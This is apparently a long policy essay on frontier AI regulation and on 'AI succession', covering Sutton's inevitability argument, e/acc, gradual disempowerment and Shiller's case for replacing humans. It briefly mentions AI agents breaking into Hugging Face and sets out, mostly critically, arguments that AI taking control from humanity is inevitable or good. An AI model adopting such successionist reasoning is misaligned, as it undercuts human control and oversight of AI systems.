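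Officials have also been clumsy with powers they already had. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. But Mowshowitz thinks this improvised attempt permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. The episode reflects badly on the department's judgment, but it also supports the case for a proper statute, because the department was using a tool designed for a different purpose.

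Regulators in most industries know less than the companies they regulate. A drug company understands its drugs better than the Food and Drug Administration does, so the law requires the company to run trials and hand over the results. AI developers also know less than the objection assumes. OpenAI was slow to understand its agents' traffic, and Anthropic had trouble with its danger thresholds.

Congress can keep rules from becoming outdated as quickly by writing the goal into the statute and letting an agency revise the details. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, however, would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators who check models, or for what counts as a safe model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Only another act of Congress could have set them. Letting an agency revise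 the details also gives officials more discretion, which looks less attractive after the events of June.

### Reforming institutions and preparing for failure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) share some of these doubts but draw a different conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. The three now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive more slowly because people and organizations take time to change.

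Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Skeptics reply that AI may discover drugs faster but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics but ask what could speed up trials, such as more testing by computer simulation or a different approach by the regulator. They criticize both people who defend existing institutions for their own sake and AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They add that some of the industry's harshest critics share the executives' view of the technology and so rely mainly on slowing it down.

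To manage the risks, they favor a broad set of defenses, including preventing misalignment, and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals might keep treating patients when their computers fail, or software companies might repair a flaw within hours. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, it matters that resilience, unlike a law that covers only the biggest spenders, works regardless of who built the model.

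Their view of the pace of change is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff before using it, while a criminal with a capable hacking agent can start immediately. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution deciding to adopt them. Slow adoption by organizations may therefore delay defenses more than attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is sensible because such results date quickly.

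These arguments don't justify leaving developers alone. Much of the work of building resilience needs public money, and hospitals and software companies can't prepare for an ability that a developer hasn't disclosed. The arguments are a stronger objection to a government spending all its effort on ten companies and neglecting everything their models might damage.

### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A large company can support requirements that a startup can't afford to meet, or support a weak rule to block a stronger one. Agencies may also grow close to the companies that supply their information and later hire their staff. On this view, the richest AI developers will shape any law that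 passes, and the public will get less competition without much more safety.

Anthropic is the usual target of this charge because its chief executive keeps proposing laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies, limit how far AI systems could take over the research that produces their successors, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) objected more mildly that Amodei was once again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier developer. Terry also reported an unenthusiastic reception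 outside Anthropic.

Sacks made a more specific criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, so his concern was reasonable if nothing else in the draft exempted small companies.

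Safety advocates thought the same draft too weak. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. Hashim adds that the court would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. The evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

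The draft would also have overridden, or preempted, some state laws. According to Hashim, these included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but not child-safety laws. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft did not obviously meet that condition.

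Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces at length. He wrote that the company had supported overriding state safety laws since 2024 only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow. He thought a national standard made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. The draft let states keep their laws on whistleblowers and children and their common law on liability. He said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The damage thresholds, he said, came from California law and probably needed another look. Mowshowitz replied that the draft had never contained a very strong federal standard. In December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team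 had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Others besides Anthropic proposed overriding state laws. The bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have done so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, treated state laws much as Anthropic's draft did, though Hashim points out that only Anthropic's would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws, so any attempt by Anthropic to write the law for itself had made little progress.

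The industry's political activity also fits the simple version of the charge poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though big companies should want strict rules if such rules mainly protect them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs stronger safeguards. Companies evidently disagree about which rules would serve them, but most of this money went toward keeping rules light. The greater danger therefore looks like the industry using its influence to get weak rules or none. The Obernolte-Trahan draft is a poor example of the industry getting its way, since groups representing industry, civil society and labor all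 opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A company's support for a rule is a reason to read it closely, but doesn't show that the rule is bad. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers benefited when the law banned Sunday liquor sales. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the ban reduced drinking. Similarly, the chemical company DuPont came to support limits on the gases that destroy the ozone layer when it expected to sell the substitutes, and the treaty that set those limits has been one of the most successful in environmental policy.

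Opponents have interests too, since Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups. That doesn't make him wrong about the 10^25 line. Both sides' proposals are better judged by what they would do. A legislator could ask whether the duties grow with a company's size, whether they would stop the sponsor from doing anything it wants, and whether anyone could strengthen them later. Amodei's November plan does reasonably well on the second question because Anthropic would have to slow down too, although Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. The leaked draft does badly on all three questions if Sacks and Hashim describe it correctly.

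Sacks would rather rely on product liability lawsuits to discipline AI companies, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Courts would be harder to capture than a single agency. But a lawsuit can't recover more than a company has, and the race models suggest that a developer achieves much less by slowing down alone than when its rivals must slow down too.

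### What rules have cost elsewhere

Safety rules can do more harm than they prevent, and not only to the companies they regulate. If a rule delays a model that would have helped find a drug, patients wait longer for that drug. Nobody can yet measure what a strict law would cost frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data, is the most studied recent example. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date, using the American trend to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals per week fell by 17.6% and the average amount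 raised per deal fell by 39.6%, with the youngest companies affected most.

These figures cover only the first few months. They may also overstate the worldwide loss, because an investor who moves money from Paris to Boston lowers the European total and raises the American one. But other studies found similar damage. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

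The biggest companies did comparatively well. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and concentration among the suppliers had risen 17% as Google's and Facebook's services gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising. This is good evidence for Sacks's worry about startups, at least where a law covers companies of every size.

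A law limited to frontier developers could spare startups the direct cost of compliance. If compliance cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue, which is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A startup with $20 million in the bank could not pay that, but a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would exempt it. Startups would still bear some of the cost through the price of the models they build on, and a company approaching the threshold might hesitate to cross it.

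Delaying a release could cost frontier developers much more than paperwork. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, holding it back for a quarter would cost the company $1.7 billion, or 17 times the annual compliance bill.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) measured delays of this kind for American medical devices. The first company to bring a new type of device to market waited 34% (about 7.2 months) longer for approval than the next one, which is discouraging for frontier developers because they would usually be first. But approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell considerably once the regulator published objective guidelines. A regulator that explained in advance what evidence it wanted might therefore avoid much of the delay, although such guidelines are harder to write for a model that has so many uses.

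Nuclear power is the favorite example of licensing's opponents. American regulators authorized no new reactor between 1978 and 2012, and utilities burned coal instead, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. The regulators' share of the blame is harder to establish. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American cost data and found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Regulation may also have raised the soft costs, for example by requiring more inspections, so those costs can't be treated as entirely separate from regulation.

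People blame a nuclear regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but rarely for the pollution from coal plants that ran because it approved nothing. An AI regulator would be under the same pressure to withhold approval, and the patients who might have benefited from a delayed model would never know. Reactors are a poor model for AI systems in other ways, since builders assemble each reactor on site and may have to tear out concrete when a rule changes.

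Regulation can also encourage useful inventions. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, points out that car safety standards led to airbags and antilock brakes, often despite resistance from manufacturers. When Congress limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud in 1974, the payment networks had to bear the losses and developed one of the first commercial applications of neural networks to detect it. Because these are favorable examples selected to support the essay's case, they show that regulation can encourage innovation, not that it usually does.

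The GDPR studies count lost deals and apps but put no value on the privacy that Europeans gained, so they can't show that the law was a mistake. They are an even weaker guide to a law meant to prevent disasters. A $10 trillion disaster would be far larger than any of these costs, but that matters only if the law makes such a disaster less likely. If a law prevents only modest harms, costs of this size could easily outweigh the benefit.

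### Whether China would take the lead

The argument about China holds only if rules would slow American developers, Chinese developers would then overtake them, and this would be worse than the danger the rules address. Many supporters of regulation accept the last claim. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is one of his reasons for opposing a pause. The other two claims depend on how big the American lead is and how much a rule would shrink it.

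The United States has a very large lead over China in computing. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026), Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers may spread their work over many smaller ones. Still, no safety rule under discussion would close a gap of that size. American export controls on advanced chips helped to create the gap, so part of the lead that opponents of regulation want to protect came from regulation.

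The lead in models is much smaller. *Regulate or Compete?* called ChatGPT's best Chinese rival "simply subpar" and concluded that America had time to write rules. But by late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese, and they were only months behind the leading American ones. Suppose the gap is six months. A rule that adds two weeks of testing before a release would use up little of it. If companies produce two generations of models a year, a rule that adds three months to each would use up the whole gap within the first year, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might, somewhat, because they learn from the models that American companies release, but nobody knows by how much. The China argument is therefore weak against disclosure or brief testing, but much stronger against a long delay that binds only American companies.

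American companies are already adopting Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Strict rules on American models could push more customers the same way, and a regulator would struggle to control a model that anyone can download. But these companies chose Chinese models before Congress had passed any of the main frontier AI bills, and mostly for price and convenience, so leaving American developers unregulated would not by itself win them back. The chairs want more American open models and binding restrictions, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

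The argument also tends to assume that China will not regulate its developers. *Regulate or Compete?* noted that Beijing had required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and that its 2021 crackdown on technology companies wiped out about $1 trillion of their market value. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

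A government can announce standards and then relax them when they become inconvenient, as companies do with their pledges. Chinese rules have served censorship as well as safety, and a developer that must filter political speech may be no more careful about biological weapons. But Beijing has been willing to impose large costs on its own industry, so it is hard to assume that it would race ahead regardless of the danger. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, American rules might make it easier for them to slow down. The two countries have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed while insisting that the chip controls stay in place.

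## The claim that AI will inevitably succeed humanity

The arguments about regulation so far depend on people still being able to choose how AI develops. Some people building it doubt that they can. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was something "we cannot stop at this point". He expected it to permanently disempower humanity, which he didn't want but preferred to everyone dying.

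Succession means AI systems taking over humanity's leading place in the world. The employee was making the inevitability claim, that succession will happen whatever people decide. The desirability claim is that succession would be good, or at least no loss. A person can hold either claim without the other, but people often treat them as one. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox in which successionists consider AI "our rightful heir" and "the next step in cosmic evolution". The first phrase suggests that succession would be good, and the second suggests that it will happen.

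In 2026, the writer Rudolf Laine drew another distinction, between control succession and experiential succession. In control succession, AI systems replace humans in making the decisions that steer the future. Governments might let AI systems set taxes, command armies and choose what scientists study, until no human could overrule them. People could live long and comfortable lives in such a world but have little say over its future. In experiential succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings whose experiences give the world value. This would happen if people stopped having children and died out, and a civilization of AI systems that could feel joy and pain carried on. AI systems could take control without replacing humans in this second sense, and they might not feel anything.

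### From Moravec to Sutton

The idea is much older than the companies now building frontier AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in detail in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which human culture would no longer depend on human bodies. He thought of these machines as humanity's offspring. He also imagined that a person might join them by having a robot surgeon replace the brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation until the whole mind ran on a machine.

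By 2015 the idea had apparently reached Google's leadership. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over the digital life-forms of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a fuller version of the testimony, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk was suing OpenAI and told the story to explain why he had helped to found it, so he had a reason to make Page sound extreme. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a milder account, relayed by Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, in which Page argued at Musk's birthday party that digital life was the "natural and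 desirable next step".

Musk may since have moved toward Page's view. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Many readers took him to be endorsing humanity's replacement, though he didn't say in the post what should happen to humanity afterwards.

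Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a similar idea into an online movement in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's early texts argue from thermodynamics that living things spread because they are good at capturing energy and using it up, and that intelligent civilizations do this on a larger scale, so the universe supposedly favors the growth of intelligence. The texts express no particular loyalty to biological life. Physics supports this argument less than it may seem to, because the second law of thermodynamics requires only that total disorder in an isolated system not fall. A forest fire, a data center and a world in which people kept AI under control would all obey that law. Many who adopted the e/acc label just want faster growth and fewer rules. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the patron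 saints of his 2023 manifesto, but insisted in it that humans would always be the masters of technology.

One of the most distinguished advocates of the inevitability claim is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He is also trying to build it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he left his employer in July 2026 to start a lab that aims to make an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

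### Sutton's four steps

Sutton set out his reasoning in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organization unites humanity behind a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

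He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Including augmented humans makes this claim much easier to accept. Even if there were a 95% chance that one or the other would succeed humanity, the chance that AI systems alone would do so might be only 20%. Torres argues that most of the Silicon Valley thinkers who want posthumans to take over want them to be people whose minds have been merged with machines or uploaded to them. Musk told the court that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims for "AI-human symbiosis". Nielsen's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses* introduces Hanson, an economist, as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans. Hanson wrote a book about emulations, which are computer copies of human brains.

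Whether an emulation counts as a human or an AI is partly a matter of definition. But if people with brain implants kept the lead, humans would still control the future, so there would be no succession in the sense used here. Sutton's argument therefore doesn't quite show that succession is inevitable, even if every step is right. It also concerns only control. Resources and power can pass to AI systems without humans disappearing, and the four steps don't imply that the systems would have experiences.

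### Whether the builders could agree

Sutton is right that humanity has no common view of how to run the world, but stopping a technology only requires those able to build it to agree to stop. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they agreed on little else. France and China refused to join and kept testing for years, but both eventually stopped. That same year, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do.

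Frontier AI has some of the features that made those limits possible, since a handful of companies build it with chips that depend on a few suppliers. But it has more commercial value than a bomb test, and better methods will let more people build the same thing later, so an agreement might hold for a while and then fail.

The length of "a while" matters because Sutton's claim has no deadline. Suppose an agreement not to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of collapsing in any decade. It would last a hundred years on average but would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand, so succession would be nearly certain in the long run. Now suppose the chance of collapse starts at 10% and halves every decade, because inspections improve and people grow used to the rule. The agreement would then have about an 81% chance of never collapsing. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.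 Succession is inevitable only if the chance of collapse stays high enough for long enough, and the lack of a world government doesn't guarantee that.

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defends a more general kind of inevitability in its essay "The future of AI is already written". The essay argues that technologies emerge when the conditions for them exist, and that attempts to steer them only cause delay. The history of invention offers some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so removing either man would hardly have mattered. But the fact that the telephone didn't depend on one inventor doesn't show what would have happened if governments had agreed to ban it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed human clone, although demand for one is small. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*,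 rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop ahead of others.

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, used to think the outcome was avoidable. According to *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett wrote in 2023 that people might disrupt it by, for instance, using AI to improve forecasting and coordination, but a 2025 piece he co-wrote left these possibilities out. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable needs to explain why those remedies would fail.

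Much of the sense of inevitability inside AI companies probably comes from the narrower fact that no company can stop the others by stopping itself. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Each developer can be right about its own position even though all of them could stop together. The belief that nobody can stop may also be partly self-fulfilling, because people who hold it don't try.

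The belief also has psychological attractions. Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that progress in AI and its risks are painful to think about, which makes people receptive to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Both criticisms are reasons not to treat the confidence of people in the industry as strong evidence, but they don't refute Sutton, because comforting or profitable beliefs are sometimes true.

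### Understanding intelligence and going beyond it

Sutton's claim that researchers will work out how intelligence works is fairly likely to prove true over centuries, but his argument may not depend on it. Developers already build models that outperform people at many tasks without being able to explain how the models do it. Sutton considers large language models a dead end because he thinks they mimic what people say instead of learning from what happens in the world. His prediction that AI will succeed humanity could still be right even if he is wrong about these models.

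Sutton's hopes depend more on people understanding intelligence than his prediction does. He describes a transition from "replicators" such as people, who can make other intelligent beings without knowing how intelligence works, to an age in which designers create intelligent beings and can alter them at will. If superintelligence arrives before anybody understands it, people will have much less influence over what succeeds them.

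In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) objects to the idea behind the step to superintelligence, that intelligence is a quantity of power that increases from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that if each generation improves on the last, some later one will surpass people. This argument depends little on which theory of intelligence one holds. Alexander also points out that the models best at translating tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. He accepts that progress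 will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human ability. Pinker doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. By October 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The history of games also suggests that human ability is not a natural limit for AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. Pinker's remark about experiments still partly holds, because a Go program can play itself millions of times in a few days, while an AI system studying human aging has to wait for people to age. Such waits could slow superintelligence down in many fields without preventing it.

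Sutton's "we won't stop" is a prediction about what researchers will choose to do, which is a separate question from whether they can go beyond human intelligence. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept that AI has no ceiling at human level and expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one alternative to handing control to AI that is not at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligence. Both accept much of Sutton's reasoning about what follows once superintelligence exists, but think people still have a choice about whether to build it.

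### Whether intelligence brings power

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition makes his step from intelligence to power seem plausible, because money, computing and influence help with nearly any goal, and a system that is better at achieving goals will tend to acquire these resources. But the definition doesn't specify whose goals the system pursues. A brilliant tax lawyer can save a client a fortune without gaining any power over that client. Similarly, if an AI system reliably pursues its owner's goals, its intelligence makes the owner more powerful and leaves a human in charge of the decisions.

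Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected. The best physicists rarely run countries, because elections, armies and inheritance don't distribute power according to intelligence. Comparing species supports Sutton's argument better. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on how people treat their forests. But chimpanzees never had courts or police to protect them from early humans, whereas AI systems are arriving in a world where they can't hold office or own property, and where people own the data centers they run on.

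Those institutions may survive without keeping power in human hands. The computer scientist David Duvenaud worries about "gradual disempowerment", in which AI that can do all human work slowly leaves people without influence. In a podcast interview with Wilbin, he describes how kings with absolute power became figureheads, and how aristocrats saw a giant new source of wealth growing around them but mostly failed to share in it. Once governments no longer needed their citizens' work, a parliament could go on passing budgets that only AI systems understood, and the owner of a data center might not dare to switch it off.

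This is a good reason not to rely on legal ownership alone, but it doesn't show that the most intelligent things must end up with power. The British crown lost its power over several centuries, through a civil war, a revolution and many acts of Parliament, and some monarchs elsewhere still rule. People's decisions affected how much power shifted and who got it. AI could leave people much less time to decide, so Sutton's inference is more plausible if superintelligence arrives quickly.

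### What inevitability would leave open

Even if all four steps hold, they don't establish when succession will come. Sutton had earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. His argument holds equally whether succession comes in 2040 or 2440. That difference matters to everyone alive today, and inevitability doesn't make delay pointless, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it pointless to treat an illness.

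The four steps also don't settle who would bring succession about or what the successors would be like. An elected government might hand over limited powers after a long public debate, or a company might lose control of a model it had rushed to release. Sutton says the outcome could be good or bad. He encourages people to see AI systems as their offspring, but Patel, who accepts all four steps, replied that kinship is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. Patel wanted to give AI systems sound values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents who disagree about morality still manage to teach their children honesty.

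Sutton's main reply was that people control little anyway. Most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and even citizens of democracies don't control their governments very much. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one person wants, because people want different futures and will fight over them. He thinks people would do better to focus on their families and their own goals. The title of Faggella's podcast episode with Sutton, "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", comes from this argument.

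Most people have little control over how AI develops, but the executives who decide whether to train a much more capable model have a good deal. Building a successor to humanity also imposes one person's preferred future on everyone else at least as much as declining to build one does.

Sutton added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. He might answer that succession could result from billions of free choices, as each person or business hands a little more work to AI. But those who refused would also have to live with the result, and if enough people could prevent succession by refusing, it would not be inevitable.

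## The claim that succession by AI would be good

A person could accept Sutton's prediction and still dread it, so the claim that succession would be good needs its own arguments. Its defenders mainly argue that value doesn't depend on biology, that AI systems would be our children, that such systems could have far better lives than ours, and that they would make wiser decisions. The last argument supports only control succession. People use the other three mostly to defend experiential succession, in which humans disappear.

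### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Larry Page's complaint that Musk was a "specieist" implies that a human life matters because of what happens in it, such as love, curiosity and pain. On this view, a machine that had these things would matter just as much, even though ours come from neurons. Preferring a human to that machine is therefore like preferring one race to another, and nobody should mind if machines take our place.

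Many opponents of succession accept the claim about neurons. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, for example, Kulveit calls it unsound to flatly deny that AI could have moral status. The comparison with racism is harder to defend.

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are more or less important than other things. He argued that humans are important to humans, and that everyone understands "it's a human being" as a reason to pull someone out of a river. By contrast, racists seldom give skin color alone as a reason. They invent claims about intelligence or character, which suggests they know that skin color by itself is not a reason. Williams also imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question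 left for any human tempted to agree with them was "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, who made the charge of speciesism famous, replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence doubters. He was right that loyalty to a group needs limits. The limit we place on loyalty to family is a reasonable model. Parents may spend their money on their own children while needier strangers go without, but they may not rob the strangers. By the same standard, people may refuse to give up their place to AI systems, but they may not torture a system that can suffer.

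The argument from equal value also fails to show that succession by AI would be good. If machines and people have equal moral value, machines have no better claim to the Earth than the people who already live here.

### Whose children they would be

Moravec called the machines he expected "mind children", and Sutton has said that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Danaher defends the idea more carefully in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. On this account, our lives get part of their meaning from the "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that continue after we die. A cancer researcher, for example, would probably find the work less worthwhile if nobody were coming afterwards. Artificial offspring could carry on such projects.

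The comparison to children isn't silly, since adoptive parents don't share genes with their children. But adopting a child doesn't disinherit the neighbors' children. Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future. An engineer's affection for a model gives the engineer no authority over those people. Danaher's argument also works if artificial offspring live alongside biological ones. And companies build AI models largely to sell the models' work, which would be harder to defend, if the models really were children, than the views of the people accused of prejudice.

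Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors for the opposite reason. They think humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value", so if climate change or incurable viruses were about to wipe us out, we should try to pass on what is best in us to machines that are at least conscious or rational. One can support creating successors for that situation without wanting humans to go extinct.

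### Shiller's case for replacement

The most explicit philosophical argument for human extinction comes from Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal Bioethics in 2017. It has four main premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We can fairly easily leave out human defects such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
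3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that sustain humans could support better lives if we gave them to artificial creatures.

Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 50 each or 100 billion artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. Total well-being would be 500 billion with the people and 9 trillion with the creatures, which is 18 times as much.

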